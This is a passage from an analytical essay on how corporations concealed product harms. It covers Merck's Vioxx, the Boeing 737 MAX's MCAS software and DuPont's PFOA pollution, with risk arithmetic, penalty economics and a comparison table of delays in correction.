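The answer came from a trial that Merck ran to test whether Vioxx could prevent colon polyps. Merck gave 1,287 people with a history of polyps 25 milligrams of Vioxx a day, an ordinary dose, and gave 1,299 others a placebo. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reports that 46 people on Vioxx had a serious clotting event, compared with 26 on placebo, a relative risk of 1.92. Ten people died in each group.

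Naproxen's supposed protection of the heart could not explain this result, because the trial compared Vioxx with a placebo. The trial's outside safety board met on September 17, 2004 and recommended stopping the trial. Merck withdrew Vioxx worldwide on September 30.

The article said that the extra risk became apparent only after 18 months of treatment. If so, people who had taken Vioxx for only a few months would have faced little extra risk and had weak grounds to sue. In 2006 the journal corrected a misstatement about the statistical test behind this claim, and the journal's consultant said the data did not show that shorter courses were safe (NEJM Clinician, 2006).

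### How early was the risk detectable?

Merck's chief executive told a Senate committee in November 2004 that, until APPROVe, the combined trials had shown no difference in confirmed heart events between Vioxx and placebo. According to Medical Xpress (2009), Joseph Ross of Mount Sinai School of Medicine and colleagues tested that claim by pooling all of Merck's placebo-controlled trials, published or not. There were 30, with 20,152 participants. Ross's team added up the results in the order in which they became available:

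| Data available by | Risk with Vioxx relative to placebo | Probability of a gap this large by chance |
|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | 2.18 | 7% |
| June 2001 | 1.35 | 5% |
| April 2002 | 1.39 | 2% |
| September 2004 | 1.43 | below 0.1% |

On this analysis, the risk was visible by June 2001, more than three years before the withdrawal. Merck said the methods were flawed, and MDedge notes that all the researchers were or had been consultants for people suing the company. Their count included deaths from any cause and every clotting event that a trial doctor reported, while Merck's chief executive was talking about events that a committee had confirmed. Repeatedly analyzing accumulating data also makes a chance finding more likely, so the 5% result of 2001 would not have been proof. But it was a good reason to run the trial that Scolnick had asked for, particularly since VIGOR and a plausible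 mechanism also suggested a risk.

The method of counting deaths also mattered inside Merck. In 2001 its trials in Alzheimer's patients showed more deaths with Vioxx than with placebo when analysts counted deaths among all patients until the end of the study, as the plan required. The difference was not statistically significant when they counted only deaths that occurred while patients were taking the pills. Alise Reicin, a senior Merck scientist, chose the second method. A company statistician warned her that even with this method, the estimated doubling of mortality needed evaluation.

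### Which heart attacks did Vioxx cause?

Suppose 10,000 people like those in APPROVe take Vioxx for a year. About 150 will have a serious clotting event. Without the drug, about 78 would have had one anyway, so Vioxx is responsible for 72 of the 150, or 48%. In general, if a drug multiplies a risk by RR, the chance that it caused any one patient's illness is

probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR

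By this formula, a drug that exactly doubles the risk causes half of the cases among its users. That share is an average, and it assumes that the drug only adds cases. If the drug also brings forward cases that would have come later, the true share is higher.

Nobody can tell the 72 patients harmed by Vioxx from the other 78, because a heart attack caused by the drug looks like any other. Doctors were also poorly placed to notice the harm. A doctor with 100 such patients on Vioxx would see about one extra event every 17 months, among middle-aged and older people who sometimes have heart attacks anyway. The same doctor would have known for years that painkillers cause bleeding ulcers, and could see that Vioxx caused fewer. Vioxx didn't stand out in the FDA's system for collecting reports of side effects either. By October 2000, the system held usable reports of 26 heart attacks in Americans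 taking Vioxx and 37 in Americans taking Celebrex.

A probability this close to the usual 50% threshold makes a case especially hard for a court to decide. A lawyer for Merck could cite the overall result of APPROVe, which gives 48%, and argue that the plaintiff must lose. The plaintiff's lawyer could cite the same trial's figures for heart problems alone, where the relative risk was 2.8, and arrive at 64%. With statistical uncertainty included, the overall result is compatible with anything from 16% to 68%. The two sides could then argue about the plaintiff's weight, smoking and blood pressure. The argument over blood pressure was harder to settle because Vioxx also raised it.

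Merck fought the cases one at a time and won most of those that reached a jury. In November 2007 it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the rest, without admitting fault.

### Merck's defense

Merck has a stronger defense than the tobacco or asbestos companies. It paid for the trials that exposed the risk, announced VIGOR's heart results 18 days after its scientists first saw them, and gave the regulator the complete count. After APPROVe, it withdrew a best-selling drug within two weeks without being ordered to. *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)* agrees that, until then, no randomized trial large enough to be conclusive had shown the risk. Merck also maintained that Scolnick and Reicin had sound scientific reasons for revising their first reaction to VIGOR.

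But Merck lacked conclusive evidence because it had not looked for it. APPROVe reached its result after about 6,400 patient-years of treatment. A trial as large as VIGOR, which recruited its patients in about six months, would accumulate that many in less than ten months. If Merck had begun such a trial when Scolnick asked for one in April 2000, it could plausibly have had an answer by the end of 2001, or somewhat later if the risk builds up slowly. Merck's prompt withdrawal of the drug in 2004 also does not excuse what it told doctors in the years before.

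Whether Merck deceived anyone is a separate question. Chesler called the evidence about the company's state of mind after VIGOR "mixed" and left it for a jury to weigh, but Merck settled with the investors for $830 million before a jury heard it. The affair built support for public registers of clinical trials and for stricter drug-safety law.

### What investors made of it

Vioxx brought in about $2.5 billion in 2003, roughly a tenth of Merck's sales. Investors had known about the heart attacks in the VIGOR trial since March 2000 and had shown some concern. Merck's shares fell 6.6% in the days after the FDA published its warning letter, according to the law firm Taft (2023). On the day Merck withdrew the drug, they fell by more than $12, or about 27%, cutting the company's value by roughly $27 billion.

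Merck's market value fell by more than five times the amount of the later settlement. Part of the gap is lost profit from the drug itself. Investors probably also expected the lawsuits to cost far more than they did, which is understandable when asbestos claims were still driving companies into bankruptcy. By the time of the settlement, the shares traded well above their price before the withdrawal, partly because of new products.

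A study of Kaiser Permanente records estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The study inferred the total from relative risks and national use of the drug, because nobody could count the cases directly. Divided among that many people, Merck's $4.85 billion settlement would come to about $35,000 to $55,000 each, before lawyers' fees.

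## Why did it take a second crash to ground the Boeing 737 MAX?

The cause of the first Boeing 737 MAX crash was much easier to trace than the cause of any one Vioxx user's heart attack. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Within nine days, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, knew that a faulty sensor had sent false data to the plane's flight-control software and had decided that the software needed to be redesigned. The FAA let the other planes keep flying in the meantime. On March 10, 2019, the same software brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, killing all 157 people on board.

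### What the software did

In 2011 Airbus was offering airlines a more fuel-efficient version of its A320. Boeing believed it had no time to design a new plane, so it decided to put larger, more efficient engines on the 737. The 737 dates from the 1960s and sits low to the ground. The previous model had only 17 inches between its engines and the ground, so the new engines did not fit in the same place, and Boeing mounted them further forward and higher up.

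The new position changed how the plane handled when its nose was high. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation, explains the problem in terms of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. A wing that meets the air too steeply loses lift, and the plane stalls. On the MAX, adding thrust at a steep angle pushed the nose up even further. In one test maneuver, pilots also felt the control column slacken where FAA rules require a smooth resistance. Boeing tried small metal vanes on the wings, and when those didn't work well enough it added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. It worked like this:

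1. A sensor on the side of the plane's nose measured the angle of attack.
2. If the angle was too steep for the plane's speed and altitude, the flight computer tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.
3. If the pilots brought the nose back up and the sensor still showed a steep angle, the computer pushed it down again.

The MAX had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. A single broken sensor could therefore make the software push down the nose of a plane that was flying normally.

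Boeing accepted this because it counted on the pilots as the backup. An MCAS failure would look like a runaway stabilizer, an emergency that pilots learn to stop by flipping two switches that cut power to the stabilizer. Federal guidance assumes they will react within four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in at least six internal documents, but the House committee found no evidence that the company told the FAA.

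In March 2016 Boeing made the MCAS software more powerful. The original version acted only in high-speed maneuvers and could move the stabilizer by 0.6 degrees at a time. The new one also worked at low speed, where it could move the stabilizer by 2.5 degrees. Engineers did not repeat their analysis of what would happen if the software failed. Even the chief project engineer, who approved the change, told the committee he hadn't known that MCAS relied on a single sensor or that it could activate repeatedly.

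### Why pilots did not know about it

Airlines wanted a plane that their existing 737 pilots could fly with little extra training, since simulator sessions are expensive. In 2014, two years before the FAA ruled on the question, Boeing announced that these pilots would not need a simulator course. Under a 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines, Boeing would have had to cut the price of each MAX it delivered to the airline by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had ordered 200 planes and had an option on 191 more, so the clause could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

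MCAS put this plan at risk. In June 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe it as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean "a greater certification and training impact". On March 30, 2016, hours after managers had approved the more powerful version, Boeing's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. That August the FAA provisionally approved computer-based training, which it expected to take about two hours.

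According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Boeing Charged with 737 Max Fraud Conspiracy* (2021), the company conspired to defraud the FAA group that evaluates training. Boeing admitted in its settlement that two of its technical pilots had learned about the change to MCAS and kept it from that group. One of those pilots, Mark Forkner, was the only person prosecutors charged, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

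Boeing left MCAS out of the manual on the grounds that unnecessary information might confuse pilots. That is a fair argument for software that should almost never activate, but only if pilots can easily handle a false activation, and Boeing's own simulator test suggested they might not.

Boeing also did not tell the FAA or the airlines about a faulty alert until after the Lion Air crash. The alert was supposed to warn pilots when the MAX's two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. In August 2017 Boeing found that it did not work on most of the fleet, and planned to repair it in 2020.

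### A defect that needed a trigger

The MAX carried passengers for 17 months without a fatal accident. Then, on October 28, 2018, a mechanic in Bali fitted a Lion Air plane with a refurbished sensor that gave false readings. On the next flight, MCAS began pushing the nose down. A third pilot riding in the cockpit realized what was happening and told the crew to flip the two switches. They landed safely in Jakarta. The captain logged several warnings but did not mention the switches, so the next crew didn't know what had worked. The following morning, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed. The flight from Bali was probably the best chance to discover the defect before it killed anyone.

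### Nineteen weeks between the crashes

On November 6 Boeing sent out a bulletin on what to do if a faulty sensor pushed the nose down, and the FAA issued an emergency directive the next day. Neither mentioned MCAS, the software that could push the nose down. The FAA had named it in a draft but deleted the reference. Airlines asked for more information, so Boeing described MCAS to them on November 10. Within two days, newspapers reported that Boeing had installed the software without telling pilots. Later that month a Boeing official told the union for American Airlines pilots that a fix might take about six weeks.

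In December the FAA estimated the risk of leaving the software as it was. Even assuming that 99 out of 100 pilots would respond correctly to a false activation, it predicted about 15 more fatal crashes and more than 2,900 deaths over the 30-year life of a fleet of 4,800 planes. Officials expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019 and let the MAX keep flying in the meantime.

That decision is more defensible than it sounds, because the risk looked much smaller over the few months before the fix. Fifteen crashes among 4,800 planes in 30 years is one crash per 9,600 plane-years (a plane-year is one plane in service for a year). About 400 planes in service for the seven months to July would add up to roughly 230 plane-years. On the FAA's figures, the chance of another crash in that time was about 2%.

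But the FAA had good reason to doubt its own estimate. By the time of the Lion Air crash, the fleet had accumulated only about 170 plane-years. If a crash happened only once in 9,600 plane-years, the chance of seeing one so early was less than 2%. The estimate could be right only if the directive had made pilots many times better at handling the fault. The FAA had assumed their success rate instead of measuring it. If crashes had continued at the rate seen so far, another one before July was more likely than not. A single crash is weak evidence for any rate, so the true risk of another by then could have been anywhere from 2% to more than 50%, but 2% was close to the most optimistic reading.

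Boeing and the FAA also kept pointing to the pilots' role. In February 2019 the FAA's head of aviation safety told two congressmen that the Lion Air crash was a "one-off". That view had some basis, since Lion Air had a poor safety record and the European Union had banned it from 2007 to 2016. But the captain and first officer had each flown 737s for more than 4,000 hours. Most plane crashes have several causes, and a manufacturer can emphasize the ones that are others' fault. Boeing therefore got some of the protection that diffuse causation gave the cigarette companies, even though everyone involved knew that MCAS had played a part.

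The Ethiopian crash made that explanation much harder to believe. It happened four months after the directive, at a different airline whose training American pilots had praised. The crew did cut power to the stabilizer, but the plane was going too fast for them to move the stabilizer by hand. After they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX, and the FAA followed on March 13.

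### Investors and airlines stayed calm

Boeing's shares fell almost 7% on the day of the Lion Air crash, partly because of news about tariffs on China. By March 1, 2019, they had risen to a record close of about $440, 23% above their price before the crash. The S&P 500 gained about 5% over the same period.

Investors knew about the first crash and about MCAS, and evidently did not expect either to cost Boeing much. They had not seen the FAA's risk estimate, which became public only in December 2019. The Securities and Exchange Commission later accused Boeing of misleading them by vouching for the plane's safety in November 2018, after an internal review had identified MCAS as a safety issue. Boeing paid $200 million in 2022 to settle without admitting wrongdoing. Its shares fell 11% in the two trading days after the Ethiopian crash, reducing its market value by about $27 billion.

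Airlines hardly reacted to the first crash either. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more planes between the two crashes, which brought the fleet to 387. Lion Air threatened in December to cancel its remaining orders but had not done so by March. On February 27, 2019, the Vietnamese airline VietJet ordered another 100.

An airline unhappy with the MAX had few alternatives. Boeing and Airbus make nearly all large airliners, and at the end of 2018 Boeing had about seven years of orders to fill and Airbus about nine. An airline that switched would have had to join the end of Airbus's queue and retrain its pilots and mechanics. For Southwest, which flew only 737s, switching would have meant changing its whole way of operating. Klein and Leffler's argument about reputation depends on cheated customers being able to take their business elsewhere, but Airbus could not have supplied many of Boeing's customers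 even if they had all wanted to leave.

In June 2019, while the MAX was grounded, the owner of British Airways signed a letter of intent to buy 200 of the planes. It presumably got a large discount, so the crashes probably did reduce what Boeing could charge, but they did not deter even a customer that had no MAX planes yet.

Passengers had even less influence before the second crash. They choose an airline and a departure time, and many never learn which model they will fly on.

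### What the grounding cost

The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States. In January 2020 Boeing put the total cost at more than $18 billion, including about $8 billion to compensate airlines. Customers can usually cancel without penalty once a delivery is a year late, and they canceled more than 600 MAX orders in 2020. Some of those cancellations had more to do with the pandemic than the grounding.

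Boeing redesigned MCAS to be less powerful and to use both sensors (Fortune, 2024). The FAA also required the simulator training that Boeing had worked hard to avoid.

In theory, a market should prevent this kind of harm. The injuries were sudden and easy to trace, the victims were passengers of Boeing's own customers, and Boeing incurred most of the financial penalty within two years. If a disaster costs $18 billion and simulator training would have cost Boeing $400 million in rebates to Southwest, avoiding the training made financial sense only if doing so added less than about 2 percentage points to the chance of a disaster. The true threshold was probably somewhat higher, because other airlines might also have wanted discounts. Boeing's managers apparently did not believe they were taking even that much risk. A penalty can deter managers only if they think they might have to pay it, and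 a dormant defect causes no accidents that would warn them.

After the first crash, prevention had become far more expensive. The eventual grounding cost roughly $900 million a month, so grounding the fleet voluntarily from November 2018 until July, when a fix was expected, would have cost about $7 billion. A manager who cared only about money would have kept the planes flying unless the chance of a second crash seemed higher than about 40%. This comparison is crude, since the fleet was smaller in 2018 and would have cost less to ground. But it helps explain why one crash was not enough, since grounding meant a large and certain loss, and both Boeing and the regulator thought a second crash was unlikely.

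Shareholders sued Boeing's directors for failing to oversee safety. In 2021 a Delaware judge allowed the case to proceed, citing allegations that the board had no committee responsible for airplane safety. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

### Did the criminal penalty change Boeing?

In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay just over $2.5 billion to avoid prosecution for fraud. NewsNation's *Boeing agrees to $2.5B settlement to resolve US criminal probe* breaks this down into $1.77 billion for airlines, $500 million for the victims' families and a $243.6 million criminal penalty. Boeing had already set aside the airlines' share, so the deal added only about $744 million to its costs.

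The Justice Department blamed the deception on specific individuals rather than the whole company, so it did not require an independent monitor, according to PubKGroup. Fox Business' *DOJ fines Boeing over $2.5B to resolve conspiracy fraud charge* reports that Boeing's chief executive likewise told employees the conduct did not reflect the company's culture. Prosecutors would drop the charge after three years if Boeing kept to the terms.

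On January 5, 2024, two days before Boeing's three-year deferred prosecution agreement was due to expire, an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX lost a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, in midair. Nobody died. Investigators found that the plane had left Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, without the four bolts meant to hold the panel in place. In June 2018, Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the same factory, had warned his managers that schedule pressure was endangering safety and had written that he was hesitant to put his own family on a Boeing plane.

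In May 2024, the Justice Department found that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to put in place the program it had promised for preventing and detecting fraud. Boeing disputed this. If the prosecutors were right, the penalty did not achieve even the specific reform it was meant to secure. This finding is more relevant than the missing bolts, which are weak evidence that the penalty failed, because the agreement was about deceiving regulators, not about factory work, and even a careful manufacturer can have an accident.

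Boeing then agreed in July 2024 to plead guilty and pay another $243.6 million (Fortune, 2024), but a judge rejected the deal that December. Under the next agreement, Boeing would pay and invest more than $1.1 billion, including $445 million more for the families, and the government would ask the court to dismiss the charge, sparing the company a conviction (Fortune, 2025). The judge dismissed it in November 2025, although he doubted that the deal served the public interest.

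### The families' lawsuits

Boeing accepted liability for the Ethiopian crash in 2021, and in return the families gave up any claim to punitive damages, so juries decide only on compensation. Boeing has settled nearly all the lawsuits over the two crashes confidentially. La Télé's *Crash d'un 737 MAX* (2026) lists the three verdicts so far: $28.45 million in November 2025, $49.5 million in May 2026 and $29 million that August. The last award went to the family of Mick Ryan, an Irish engineer who worked for the United Nations. *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash* (Finn, 2026) reports that his widow heard Boeing admit full responsibility in a public courtroom for the first time. Sky TG24's *Boeing, 29 mln alla famiglia di una vittima della tragedia* (2026) reports that two more cases were still pending.

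If Boeing owed $30 million for each of the 346 victims, the total would be more than $10 billion, about four times the 2021 criminal settlement. Boeing has probably paid much less. The first Lion Air families to settle, in 2019, reportedly received about $1.2 million for each victim.

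## Can hiding a harm pay, even after the penalties?

Boeing lost far more on the 737 MAX than simulator training would have cost. A firm is more likely to profit from hiding a harm that is slow and hard to trace. DuPont's pollution with PFOA, the chemical it used to make Teflon, is a good case for estimating how much more likely, because lawsuits made thousands of internal documents public, including a memo on the 1984 meeting at which executives decided to go on polluting.

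### What the executives knew

DuPont began using PFOA in 1951 at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia. By the early 1960s its chief toxicologist had found that the chemical enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits, according to Shapira and Zingales. In 1978 a company doctor noted raised liver enzymes in workers' blood. By the end of the 1970s DuPont also knew that PFOA builds up in the body and does not break down in the environment.

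3M, which supplied DuPont with PFOA, told the company in 1981 that the fetuses of exposed rats had eye and nostril defects. DuPont then checked the babies of seven women who had worked with PFOA while pregnant, and two had eye and nostril defects. Seven babies are too few to prove that PFOA was the cause, but the defects matched those in the rats. DuPont moved women of childbearing age away from PFOA but did not warn the authorities or the plant's neighbors.

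In 1984 DuPont employees quietly collected tap water from their own homes and from public fountains nearby, and some of the samples contained PFOA. That May the heads of nine business units met the chief toxicologist and legal staff to choose between three options:

1. Stop using PFOA, which managers thought would put $100 million to $200 million of profit a year at risk.
2. Keep using it but install an incinerator, which would cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run.
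3. Keep using it and change nothing.

The medical and legal departments favored stopping. The executives chose the third option, and DuPont went on to more than double production.

The executives may have believed that the danger was small. The memo, which leaves out key findings, records a consensus that PFOA "does not pose a health hazard at low level chronic exposure". Shapira and Zingales acknowledge that the documents contain no clear evidence of a conscious decision to harm anybody. But the documents do show that executives knew a toxic and unusually persistent chemical was in the drinking water and chose not to find out much more about it.

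### The arithmetic

Stopping never made financial sense. The future profits from PFOA were worth about $1.1 billion in 1984, and the eventual penalties only about $100 million, so a company that cared only about money would have kept using the chemical even if it had been certain of getting caught. The incinerator was a closer call. Shapira and Zingales discount each penalty to 1984 at 9.8% a year, which gives roughly these values:

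| Year | What DuPont paid or committed | Amount | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | State fine | $0.2 million | under $0.1 million |
| 2005 | Drinking-water class action, including a health study and medical monitoring | $457 million | $64 million |
| 2005 | Settlement with the EPA for withholding information | $16.5 million | $2 million |
| 2017 | Settlement of about 3,500 lawsuits | $671 million | $31 million |
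| | Total | $1,144 million | $97 million |

Dividing the incinerator's cost, $18.8 million in 1984 terms, by $100 million gives the 19% threshold for the chance of getting caught.

Shapira and Zingales also summarize the result as a $1 billion penalty in 2017 that was worth only $100 million in 1984. That shorthand implies an interest rate of about 7%. At 9.8%, $1 billion paid in 2017 was worth $46 million in 1984. The full calculation still comes to about $100 million because DuPont paid a large part of the total in 2005.

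The threshold is very sensitive to the timing of the payments:

| Timing of the penalties | Value in 1984 | Break-even chance of being caught |
|---|---|---|
| Everything postponed to 2017 | $52 million | 36% |
| As it happened | $100 million | 19% |
| Ten years sooner | $255 million | 7.4% |
| Twenty years sooner | $650 million | 2.9% |

(Shapira and Zingales give $746 million and 2.5% for the last row, but their 9.8% rate produces the figures shown here.) Imposing the same penalties ten years earlier would have affected the decision as much as multiplying them by two and a half.

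The choice of interest rate also matters. Shapira and Zingales use the rate on short-term Treasury bills, but most of the money was due more than 20 years later. Using the ten-year Treasury rate at the time of the meeting, 13.5%, would raise the break-even chance to about 25%. Later claims hardly change the result, because another $1 billion paid in 2025 would have been worth only about $22 million in 1984.

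### What were the chances of getting caught?

No document records the probability that the executives had in mind. Shapira and Zingales argue that it was almost certainly below 19%, because the case against DuPont succeeded only through a series of unlikely events:

- A family of farmers whose cattle were dying found Robert Bilott through a family connection. Bilott normally defended chemical companies, and so knew how to find one passing reference to an obscure chemical among tens of thousands of documents.
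- A DuPont lawyer had written candid emails about PFOA without realizing that the company's servers kept them.
- West Virginia's supreme court had just begun to let people who had been exposed to a toxic substance sue for the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. A similar case against 3M stalled in Minnesota, which had no such rule.
- The victims' lawyers spent settlement money on health research.

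If these four events were independent and each had an even chance, DuPont had about a 6% chance of getting caught in this particular way. The chance of it getting caught somehow must have been higher, because another lawyer might have found the documents or an employee might have talked. In fact, Bilott learned about PFOA only because 3M announced that it was phasing the chemical out, after a 3M employee had reported concerns to the regulator.

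The reporting record better supports a low estimate of the chance of getting caught. In 1991 the EPA offered chemical companies reduced penalties if they disclosed risks they should already have reported. They sent in 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous 15 years. Some may have been trivial, since companies had every reason to disclose anything doubtful while the offer lasted. Still, an executive in 1984 could reasonably have expected the EPA not to notice an unreported risk.

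The size of the penalty the executives expected is also unclear. Shapira and Zingales assume that they foresaw the actual penalty, partly because company insiders called PFOA the "number one legal issue". But the article dates that phrase to the 1980s in one passage and to the early 1990s in another, so it may be weak evidence of what the executives thought at the meeting. If they expected to pay less, the incinerator would have looked like an even worse investment.

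In hindsight, DuPont would have saved about $80 million in 1984 terms by installing the incinerator. Its gamble probably made financial sense at the time, but it lost. A single case can't show how often such gambles succeed, and the available cases are a biased sample because companies that are never caught don't have to give their memos to a court.

### Why all three checks failed together

Courts, regulators and a firm's reputation are supposed to back each other up. If each had an independent 30% chance of stopping a polluter, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 66%. But if all three needed the same internal documents, and those documents had a 30% chance of coming out, the combined chance would be at most 30%. DuPont's case was much closer to the second situation, since for decades hardly anyone outside DuPont and 3M knew anything about PFOA.

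The neighbors couldn't sue over a chemical they had never heard of, and regulators knew little more. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which DuPont had helped to shape, let companies keep using existing chemicals unless the EPA had evidence of a substantial risk, and the manufacturers held most of the evidence. DuPont used several names for PFOA in its reports, which made the reports harder to connect. Its own safety guideline for the community was 1 part per billion, but after the farmers complained, a team appointed jointly by DuPont and the regulator raised the acceptable level to 150. The state official who signed an early agreement with DuPont later joined the consulting firm that the company hired to carry it out.

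Concern for its reputation failed to deter DuPont partly because the company was the biggest employer in the area and a major advertiser. Victims said no local journalist would cover the story, and people walked out of restaurants when the farmers came in. National newspapers took an interest only after the lawsuits produced documents they could safely quote. In 2003 a public relations firm proposed that DuPont hire leading scientists as consultants, which would also prevent them from advising the plaintiffs.

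### Managers who left before the bill arrived

The 19% threshold applies to an owner who holds the shares from 1984 to 2017. A manager who retired in 1995 would have seen the incinerator's cost lower profits every year, but none of the penalties, which began in 1997. DuPont's executives held share options, and their bonuses depended on earnings. A manager in that position who cared only about money would have rejected the incinerator no matter how likely detection was, unless investors were going to learn of the problem early enough to mark down the shares.

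The press also did little to punish DuPont's directors and executives. Of the 29 people on the company's board in 1984, 19 had died or retired by 2003, when serious coverage of PFOA began, and Shapira and Zingales found no articles linking the other ten to the pollution. Nothing in the internal documents indicates that the board took part in the decision. Of the executives who sent or received those documents, only Bruce Karrh, the chief medical officer, was named in the coverage, and his department had wanted to stop using the chemical. Chad Holliday, chief executive for most of the 2000s, wrote a book on sustainable business and later chaired the boards of Bank of America and Shell.

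Chief executives may face greater career risks today. Lel (2023), in *Toxic CEOs, ESG Funds as Watchdogs, and the Labor Market Outcomes*, studied American companies over roughly the first two decades of this century. After the EPA took action against a company, its chief executive's chance of dismissal was 1.8 percentage points higher, an increase of about a fifth. These chief executives also lost about 8% of their seats on other companies' boards within three years. The effect appeared mostly after 2010 and was stronger where funds that invest on environmental and social grounds owned more of the shares. Two earlier studies of private lawsuits from 2000 to 2007 found no such effects.

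These penalties fall on whoever is in charge when the EPA acts. That is a reasonable deterrent if the violation is recent, but when a harm takes 20 years to come out, the penalties mostly punish the successors of the people who made the decision.

### Do customers and investors punish polluters?

Like DuPont, companies in larger samples lost little goodwill. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, ran an event study of 478 violations between 1980 and 2000. Shares fell by an average of 1.69% when the press first reported an allegation. They compared the fall in market value with what the company had to pay by law to find out how much of such losses was damage to reputation.

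In the 148 cases with data on penalties, legal costs including cleanup averaged 2.26% of the company's market value, more than enough to explain the average 0.62% fall in share price. When Karpoff and colleagues left out cases that the press had first reported at the settlement stage, legal costs left about a fifth of the loss unexplained, but a gap that size could easily have been due to chance. Share losses were larger when the eventual fine or damages award was larger, and did not depend on the type of harm.

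Companies that deceive their investors lose far more than companies that pollute. *Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* found that companies lost an average of 38% of their market value when news came out that they had falsified their accounts. About 9 of those 38 percentage points were a correction to the inflated accounts, and about 3 were expected fines and settlements. The other 25 were lost reputation, because investors, customers and suppliers would now offer worse terms. That figure is the remainder after subtracting the rest, so it may include other losses, such as the cost of replacing managers, but the contrast with pollution is too large for those to explain.

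*Effects of harmful environmental events on reputations of firms* examined 73 incidents involving oil and electric power companies between 1970 and 1992. The incidents were chosen because they caused ill will without affecting product quality or betraying the trust of workers or suppliers. The study found no significant fall in share prices overall. Karpoff's 2014 survey of the research describes the same difference between harming trading partners and harming outsiders, such as DuPont's neighbors or the children who breathed leaded exhaust.

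The asset manager Mirova points out in a summary of the 2005 study that the data end before social media and mainstream sustainable investing, either of which could have made reputation matter more. Brady, Evans and Wehrly tested this with newer cases in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (2019). They reproduced the original results and found that in the more recent period, share prices fell less and there was still no significant reputational penalty on average. Fines had risen in dollars but shrunk relative to the companies' value.

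These studies cover only violations that became public. They show that a damaged reputation adds little to the legal penalty once a polluter is exposed, but they can't measure what happens to companies whose harm stays hidden.

### When the fine costs less than complying

Some violations are profitable even when the company gets caught. Atkinson (2023), in *Profiting from Pollution*, studied civil cases the EPA brought under the Clean Air Act against power plants, refineries and other fixed sources of pollution. A company that puts off buying pollution controls can invest the money in the meantime, and the EPA has a computer program for estimating that gain. Atkinson reconstructed the program's calculation and compared the gain with the penalty in each case.

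In 36% of cases the company still profited after paying the penalties. Almost all the largest violations were profitable, because penalties did not increase as much as the savings did. The average penalty was $1.1 million, while the average gain from the delay was $5.3 million.

ASARCO's copper smelter in Arizona is one example. Under a 2015 settlement, the company had to spend about $150 million to comply with rules it had broken since 2005, and another $13.5 million on a fine and local projects. Atkinson estimates that ASARCO had gained about $33 million by delaying compliance, which left it some $19 million better off after the fine and projects. The estimate is probably too low because it counts only about four years of delay.

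In every profitable case, the law would have allowed the EPA to demand a larger penalty. These companies were mostly delaying an expense rather than concealing an unknown danger, so the 36% doesn't measure how often concealment is profitable. It does show that a penalty smaller than the savings won't deter a company, even when the penalty is sure to come.

### Companies that cannot pay

If the real chance of catching DuPont was 6%, penalties about three times as large would have made the incinerator worthwhile. A company of DuPont's size could probably have paid them, but a smaller one might have had too few assets to pay.

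Shavell analyzed this limit in a 1986 article, *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Suppose a smaller company had faced DuPont's choice in 1984, with a single court judgment due in 2005. At 9.8% interest, the incinerator's cost of $18.8 million in 1984 is equivalent to about $134 million in 2005. A company with less than that to lose in 2005 would have saved money by polluting, even if it was certain to be caught and however large the damages. A company can also make itself poorer on purpose by paying large dividends while the lawsuits continue.

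The same logic gives a large company a reason to put its most hazardous work into a separate, smaller one. Shortly before it lost its first major PFOA trial in 2015, DuPont spun off the unit that handled the chemical into a new company, Chemours. Shapira and Zingales don't claim that the lawsuits were the main reason for the spin-off, and the judge warned that it would not necessarily protect DuPont from liability. When journalists asked about the trials, DuPont referred them to Chemours.

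## Which feature delayed correction most, and are five cases enough to tell?

DuPont could take a risk on PFOA because the harm was hard to trace and the penalties were decades away. The five main cases suggest something similar, since correction took longest when people could not easily connect injuries to the product and no regulator had to approve it before sale. But five cases are too few to settle which feature delayed correction most, especially since correction came late in all of them.

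### The five delays

The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* (2001) compares histories of environmental hazards by asking when the first credible scientific warning came and what regulators and others did about it. The same questions, with a few more, give this comparison:

| Product | First credible warning | First evidence that the maker knew | Correction | Delay after the warning | Who was harmed | Who forced the change |
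|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | 1950, studies of lung cancer patients | 1953, R. J. Reynolds chemist's review | Gradual, from about 1970 to the 1998 settlement | 20 to 48 years | Smokers | Health campaigners, governments and states that sued |
| Asbestos | 1898, British factory inspector | 1935, executives' letters | 1973, when American use began to fall | 75 years | Mostly workers | Workplace regulators and courts, helped by substitutes |
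| Leaded gasoline | 1922, chemist's letter about street dust | 1922, reply to the Surgeon General | 1976, when a court upheld limits on lead | 54 years | Everyone near traffic, especially children | The EPA, helped by carmakers |
| Vioxx | March 2000, VIGOR trial | March 2000, research chief's email | September 2004, withdrawal | 4.5 years | Patients | Merck, after its own trial |
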